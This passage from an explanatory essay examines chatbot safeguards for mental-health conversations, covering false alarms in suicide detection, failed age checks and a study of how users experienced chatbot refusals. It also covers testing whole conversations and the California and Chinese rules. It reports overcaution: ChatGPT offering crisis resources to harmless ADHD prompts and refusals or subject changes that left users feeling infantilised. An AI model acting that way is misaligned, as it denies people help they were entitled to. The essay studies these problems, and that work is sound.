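Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if what it looks for is rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million incorrectly, so only one alarm in eight would be right. Spending five minutes on each alarm would require about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

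A false alarm that only displays a hotline number does little harm, although teenagers may learn to ignore such messages. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't call for one. A false alarm that brings in a parent or the police is much more serious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read flagged conversations and the messages around them, and that the company tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Human review should reduce mistakes, but it also means that strangers read what people wrote in confidence.

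Safeguards for teenagers depend on identifying which users are teenagers. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) warns that age prediction can classify a 13-year-old as an adult. She also argues that safety and privacy conflict less often than companies suggest. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. When testers said they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched those accounts to the teen protections.

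A safeguard can hurt users even when it works as intended. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They counted changing the subject as a refusal, as well as declining outright. One man told a chatbot that drinking tired him more now that he was older, and it told him to see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what the company would do with what he had said. Another user said a refusal felt like losing a friend.

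The survey responses were milder. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is the midpoint, users rated the refusals in the scenarios 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the immediate ones (3.49). The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal themselves, and Tang and colleagues took their scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts, which tend to describe bad experiences. Refusals clearly distress some people, but the study can't show how many.

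How a chatbot refuses also matters. One woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because the gentle changes left her unsure what was happening. Temporary switching between models could have the same problem, since Turley promised only that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The same woman also proposed a "listening mode", in which people could keep writing but the chatbot would stop answering in its usual voice. Two other users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing.

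### What emotionally sensitive services would need

Developers would need to test whole conversations, including ones in which the user never mentions a crisis. They should publish the number and length of the conversations, the starting rates and the point at which each conversation first fails. They should also send the same message after different conversation histories, and test the finished product as well as the model. Testing the model alone would not reveal problems like one in Common Sense Media's tests, where ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about hearing voices to ask which of two responses the user preferred.

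A service also needs people who can take over quickly. Common Sense Media found that explicit disclosures in some mental health apps for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. One professional told Tang and colleagues that clinicians ask people with suicidal thoughts about plan, intent, means and access, and respond more strongly as the danger grows. A chatbot service could similarly respond to a first hint with a question and call someone only if the danger is serious. It should explain this before the user confides in it, because some people avoid crisis lines for fear that the police will come.

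Usage limits would have to count time across all conversations. They should also use the provider's clock, since teenagers could get around ChatGPT's parental Quiet Hours by changing their device's time zone.

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't require a person to take over the conversation or the developer to test long conversations. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but that count won't include crises the chatbot missed.

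China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025. The draft went further than California's law. It would have required a person to take over when a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, and the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It also called for providers to give adults and children a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service. The final rules may differ in detail.

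The California law would probably have done little for the withdrawn woman, who was an adult and never mentioned suicide. A duty to assess dependence could have covered her, but the provider would have needed to monitor her private conversations for a month and decide when her liking for the chatbot justified stepping in.
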